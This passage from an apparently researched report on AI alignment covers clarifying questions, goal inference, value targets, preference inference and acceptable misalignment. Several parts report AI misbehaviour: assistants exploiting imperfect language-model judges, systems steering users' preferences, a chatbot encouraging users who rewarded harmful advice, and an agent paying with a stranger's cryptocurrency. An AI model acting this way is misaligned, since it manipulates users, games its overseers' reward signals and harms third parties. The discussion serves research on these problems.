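ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

It should ask. But if she can correct a wrong order afterwards with a loss of 0.2, ordering now is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, and asking is no longer worthwhile. Puréeing tomatoes can't be undone, so the first comparison applies there.

Many earlier methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most. Such a method might ask whether the milk should go on the left or the right of the fridge because the assistant is completely unsure, even though the user doesn't care. Calculating the value of the answer avoids such questions, because an answer has no value if it doesn't change the user's result.

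A language model makes the calculation possible in ordinary language by proposing a few things the user might want, scoring how well each fits the conversation, and simulating the user's answers. In a simulated household, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated meal preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The first method looks only one question ahead, and the users in the test were simulated.

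Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. In a question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when the researchers gave it more time to reason. They suggest that reasoning models use the extra time to improve an answer, without checking whether they have interpreted the request correctly.

### Objectives that nobody listed

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals expressed in natural language. The Minecraft assistant can have 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because each is a combination of the same ten options at 1,100 known places. A request to plan a birthday party has no such list of places to fill in.

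The objective may also change. In an example from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a user first asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. Ma and colleagues replace the single fixed objective of the original assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A language model proposes new goals after each exchange, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

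The ranking can find the right goal only if it is among the candidates, and a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that generating it is the hard part. When the candidates included the right answer, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the method had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only a third of the time, about the same as the alternatives.

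Users also may not have a complete goal for the assistant to discover. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds simulated users who work out what they want as the conversation goes on. The assistant's questions can help such users form their goals, and an assistant that waits for a settled goal may wait too long.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the problem by not inferring a goal. It trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the choices to the programmer. This is safer if the assistant would have guessed the goal wrongly, but it limits the help to work that would be much the same whatever the programmer wants.

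### What carries over from robots

The strongest reason to expect lessons from robotics to transfer is that some have already reappeared in language models. In both Minecraft and conversation, an assistant does better when it trains with a realistic model of people. In both fields, general training also leaves a similar gap between doing a task and working with a person. The robot model π0.5 learned to handle parts long before it could hand them over reliably. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, practice with a realistic user improved creative writing and editing most, and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

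The two fields are also merging. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to infer a human partner's private goal in a construction task, and separate rules to check that the robot's plan is physically possible. Nguyen-Hien's and Ma's methods partly address the objection that a neural network has no obvious place for a belief about what the user wants, because they keep that belief outside the network as a list of sentences that a person can read.

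The reliable reward in the robot experiments doesn't carry over as easily. In Minecraft, a computer checks each block against the plan, so the reward is never wrong. In a conversation, the judge is usually another language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their automatic scores agreed with people's judgments on the quality of 41 out of 57 answers. An assistant trained against such a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and testing for this reason, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) gives the same warning about training simulated users. The judge that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is harder to fool than a user who sees less, but its score is still a proxy for what the user wants.

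A person at a table also sees what the robot is doing, and both Minecraft players see every block, but someone who asks an agent to reorganize her files may see only a short summary of what it did. This weakens the case for acting first and relying on corrections. In the milk example, ordering now was worth 0.94 because the user always noticed a mistake. If she notices only half the time, ordering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the assistant should ask instead. An assistant that overestimates how much the user sees will ask too rarely.

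Finally, one language model serves many people. The Minecraft researchers could base their model of the person on five players because everyone was doing the same kind of task. Users of a chatbot differ in what they want, how clearly they say it and how much they mind being asked. If the penalty for a question is 0.4 for an impatient user instead of 0.1, asking about the milk is worth 0.6 to her, less than the 0.7 from ordering at once. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to adjust to penalties that someone states in advance, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains separate versions with patient and impatient simulated users. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to infer a user's patience from the same few messages it uses to work out what she wants.

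## Whether the user's objective is the right thing to match

The formal methods described so far assume that a user has one stable objective and that a machine succeeds if it serves that objective. Suppose a cook is making soup for herself and her father. She tells her kitchen robot to keep adding salt until she says stop. Then the phone rings and she leaves the room. Whether the robot should keep adding salt depends on what counts as her objective.

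### One request, six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could match, each of which leads to a different dinner in the soup example.

| What the robot matches | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keeps pouring salt until she comes back | She gets what she said, not what she meant |
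| Expressed intentions | Adds one teaspoon, the amount she had in mind | She doesn't know that the stock is already salty |
| Revealed preferences | Adds two teaspoons, because she usually adds more at the table | She may wish she could break the habit |
| Informed preferences | Adds half a teaspoon, as she would ask if she knew about the stock | She could know all the facts and still want something harmful |
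| Interests | Adds none, because she has high blood pressure | Her interests may conflict with other people's |
| Values | Leaves the pot unsalted, because salt is dangerous for her father, and lets her salt her own bowl | Somebody has to decide whose values apply |

Gabriel gives the assistance game as an example of the third target. This target has the advantage that a machine can observe behaviour. But people rarely face emergencies, so a machine can learn little from their behaviour about what they would want in one. People also adapt to what they can get. A robot that watched someone who could afford only thin soup might conclude that she likes it thin. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it.

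Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but the robot then needs a theory of how to correct what it observes. Interests are also hard to apply. Most accounts of well-being include autonomy, so a robot that always overrode the cook's taste for salt would damage one of her interests to protect another.

Gabriel favours values partly because a principle can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so the last robot in the table lets the cook salt her own bowl but not her father's.

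### When behaviour fits more than one goal

A robot that learns from behaviour has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Suppose the cook salts her food at 73% of dinners. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, salted food is worth 1 more to her than unsalted. But perhaps the sight of the salt tempts her, which adds 2 to the weight of salted food in her choice without making it worth more to her. In that case unsalted food is worth 1 more to her, and she still salts her food 73% of the time, because −1 + 2 = 1.

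The robot should put the salt on the table under the first account and leave it in the cupboard under the second. Hiding the salt as a test wouldn't show which account is right, because if she didn't fetch it, she might be glad it was gone or might have forgotten it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the right planner. An AI that maximizes one of these reward functions could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case, judged by her true reward function.

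Scientists often choose between explanations by taking the simplest. Here that doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three of the simplest explanations are useless:

- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever her reward function was.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always does it.
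- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always picks what she hates most.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior also has an opposite that is about equally simple. A noisily rational person chooses an option of value Q with probability proportional to e^(βQ), which stays the same if β and Q both change sign. A cook for whom soup is worth 1 and salad 0 will choose soup 99.3% of the time if β is 5. So will a cook for whom soup is worth −1 and salad 0, if β is −5, meaning she tends to choose what she likes least. Asking the cook what she prefers wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a cook who reliably acts against her wishes would also give the wrong answer.

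Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most of us would accept for a user's behavior is more complicated than the useless explanations, because it has to include the strength of each of the user's biases.

They answer that an AI needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn from behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. Requiring β to be positive, for example, rules out the mirror-image cook. An AI could also look at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, she may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want him to win and think his confident manner means that he does. The AI could tell which from her thoughts, but only if it knew how to interpret them.

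*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller assumption, that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Habits then make sense as a way to avoid planning, and a considered choice is better evidence than a hurried one. The robot learns more about what the cook wants if she tastes the soup before salting it than if she salts it without tasting. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to put into practice.

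The two accounts of the cook's salting habit are both plausible, which makes them more troublesome for a designer than the idea that she always does what she hates. A designer who builds one of them into a system makes a judgment about the user that the user's behaviour may never confirm or refute. This is a harder problem than a wrong human model that an experiment could expose, such as a robot's assumption that people are teaching it when they aren't.

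### Values with no common measure

A robot that understood all the user's mistakes would still face a difficulty if no single reward function could represent what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two options, like the cook choosing between her mother's dinner and a healthier one.

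Now suppose the job abroad comes with a 1% raise. She would rather have the job with the raise than without it, but she still can't choose between emigrating and staying. No utility function U describes her, because U would have to assign staying the same value as the job both with and without the raise, while assigning the job a higher value with the raise.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, bases a broader argument on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, these values have no correct weights for better data to reveal. His view is a philosophical thesis and could be wrong, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have gaps in their preferences.

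A traditional defence of utility functions is that anyone with such gaps can be exploited. Suppose the woman holds the job offer with the raise. She has no preference between that job and staying, so she might give up the offer and stay. She also has no preference between staying and the job without the raise, so she might then accept that job. She has now lost the raise, though neither exchange seemed to make her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, she would refuse the second exchange.

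A machine can allow for gaps by scoring each value separately and rejecting an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Spizzirri objects that this only delays the problem. To act, the machine must still weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical.

If such decisions are rare, however, having the assistant ask the user is a good answer to the objection. For example, it can ask someone whether she wants to emigrate before it arranges the move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people readily trade one value against another in narrow settings, such as quality against price when they buy groceries. A single reward function can work well there. The objection therefore matters little for a robot that makes soup, but much more for an assistant that manages large parts of someone's life.

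Spizzirri objects only to specifications of value that stop responding to the process they govern, and includes assistance games in this criticism. That is only partly fair, because the robot in an assistance game continually updates its belief about the user's objective, though under a fixed assumption that the objective never changes.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this last assumption. In its model, the person's reward function can change at every step, and the machine's actions can affect how it changes. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against the other.

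In a second example, the assistant can change what the user wants. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each is worth +100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows him one at each of ten steps, the total is −1,000 when all ten are scored by his original preferences and +1,000 when they are scored by his new ones.

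| Who scores the ten steps | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually follow the second row, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Over more than two steps, such a system gains by converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob had already been one at the start, the first row would favour keeping him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot with the same fault might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user approved of them when it learned his preferences.

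We can't tell from the numbers which row is right. If the system had instead persuaded Bob to take piano lessons, which he hated at first and then loved, the totals could be the same, and many people would be glad of its influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring behaviour when preferences change, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that it left the system unable to act in many settings.

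Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps in Bob's case. Over two steps, converting him yields a total of −100 + 100 = 0, so the system gains nothing by doing it. But Carroll and colleagues found that a shorter planning horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

One reply is that much apparent change in preferences is really learning. If a user tries oat milk and finds she likes it, the machine can treat her as having had a fixed preference she didn't know about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for changes that come from better information, but not for addiction or for a person who deliberately takes up a new way of life, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

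Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because friends aren't trained to maximize the satisfaction we report. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval, it learned to encourage the few who rewarded it for harmful advice.

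An assistant may also influence which tasks people give it. Suppose it gets soup right 60% of the time and toast 95% of the time, and receives a reward of 1 for each success. If it maximizes its total reward across tasks, it has an incentive to persuade the cook to ask for toast. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving gaps in the assistant's preferences. It would have a full ranking of the ways to make soup and of the ways to make toast, but no preference between a day of soup and a day of toast, so it would have no reliable tendency to steer the cook toward either. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

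### Serving the user at someone else's expense

The definition of an ε-aligned robot includes only the user's losses. A robot that helps a burglar as well as any robot could is therefore exactly aligned, with ε = 0. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on a single human operator, which makes this problem easy to miss. The problem also arises when the user isn't a criminal. The OpenAI agent that paid for a purchase with money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet finished its task, but at the stranger's expense.

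Most users care about other people, so a faithful machine should take on some of that concern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe models in which one person's utility includes a share of other people's. Suppose an action benefits the user by 10 and harms her neighbour by 50, and she gives the neighbour's losses a tenth as much weight as her own. The action is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 to her, and a faithful machine carries it out, although their combined welfare falls by 40. It would refuse only if the weight were above 0.2. A machine that relies on its user's concern for others will therefore protect her family better than it protects strangers, because she gives her family more weight.

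Gabriel's alternative is to let the user direct the machine within limits she can't change. Somebody has to set those limits, and he doubts that anyone could do so by finding the true moral theory. Even someone who found it couldn't convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on the rest. He instead looks for a fair way to choose principles, and considers three possible methods.

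One approach is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support, but they give no guidance on most of what an assistant does. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But it also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant, and companies had written more of the documents than any other group.

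Another approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks people choosing this way would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want people to keep opportunities to control it and insist that it benefit the worst-off. Since nobody actually lacks this knowledge, philosophers still have to argue about what people without it would choose.

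The third approach combines people's actual views, and it runs into a well-known difficulty with voting. Suppose three members of a household rank their dinners like this:

1. soup, salad, toast
2. salad, toast, soup
3. toast, soup, salad

Suppose a robot makes dinner for three people. Two of them prefer soup to salad, two prefer salad to toast, and two prefer toast to soup. Whichever dish the robot makes, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel notes that any rule for consistently combining people's rankings will break some mild condition of reasonableness. People might avoid having to combine their preferences for every decision by discussing and voting on general principles.

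Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences as the target of alignment. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. We already expect something similar of accountants, who work for their clients but shouldn't falsify accounts for them. Under this proposal, developers don't need one set of values for every system. Alignment also becomes partly a political task, because the people affected may not agree, and some will have more power in the negotiations than others.

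### How much mismatch to tolerate

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. This process involves putting abstract values into practice in different settings, allowing for the cognitive limits of people and machines, and balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. The review criticizes high-level definitions, such as Fisac and colleagues', for setting a broad goal without giving direction for reaching it.

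Their definition fits the objections above better than a one-time match with a fixed objective does. But unlike the ε definition, it provides no test of whether the process has succeeded. A single researcher also classified all the material, and the search ended before most of the agents in this report's recent cases existed.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, suggest when the result might be good enough. They write about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and argue that full alignment of such robots is impossible. No group can legitimately choose values for everyone, any list of values will leave something out or contain conflicts, values change, and engineers can't encode them in all their complexity. Getting as close as possible isn't a sufficient aim either, since a closely aligned robot could still do something that society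 finds unacceptable.

They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall however carefully the builders design it, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. For robots, van Lier and colleagues set three conditions on the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions:

- There must be credible limits on the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the people exposed to it are.
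- Someone must be able to justify the risk publicly, including who bears it and who had the power to accept it.
- People must be able to reassess it as circumstances change, as when hotter summers make playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

A robot might therefore be acceptable if it drops a plate at one dinner in 100, but not if it starts a fire at one in 10,000. The second condition addresses harm to others, which a limit on the user's loss does not cover. A robot that endangered only a few people would still fail this condition if they were all workers who had no say in whether to use it.

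The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but, as van Lier and colleagues note, it doesn't fully specify how. They propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first make a robot's abilities clear, for instance by not giving it eyes that can't see. Experts then decide where it can be used safely. Next, an organization such as a hospital or museum tries it out under supervision and works out which learned behaviours are acceptable. People may take the robot home only after this trial, and it must stay within those limits there.

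This plan works only if we can anticipate roughly what the robot might do. Van Lier and colleagues think we can, because we live with animals whose actions we can't predict exactly but whose bodies and habits limit what they do. The comparison works best for a robot with wheels and a gripper, and is much weaker for a software agent with internet access, whose possible actions are harder to infer from its form. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems built on language models to future work. They also don't specify who would oversee each stage or what laws would make developers follow the plan.
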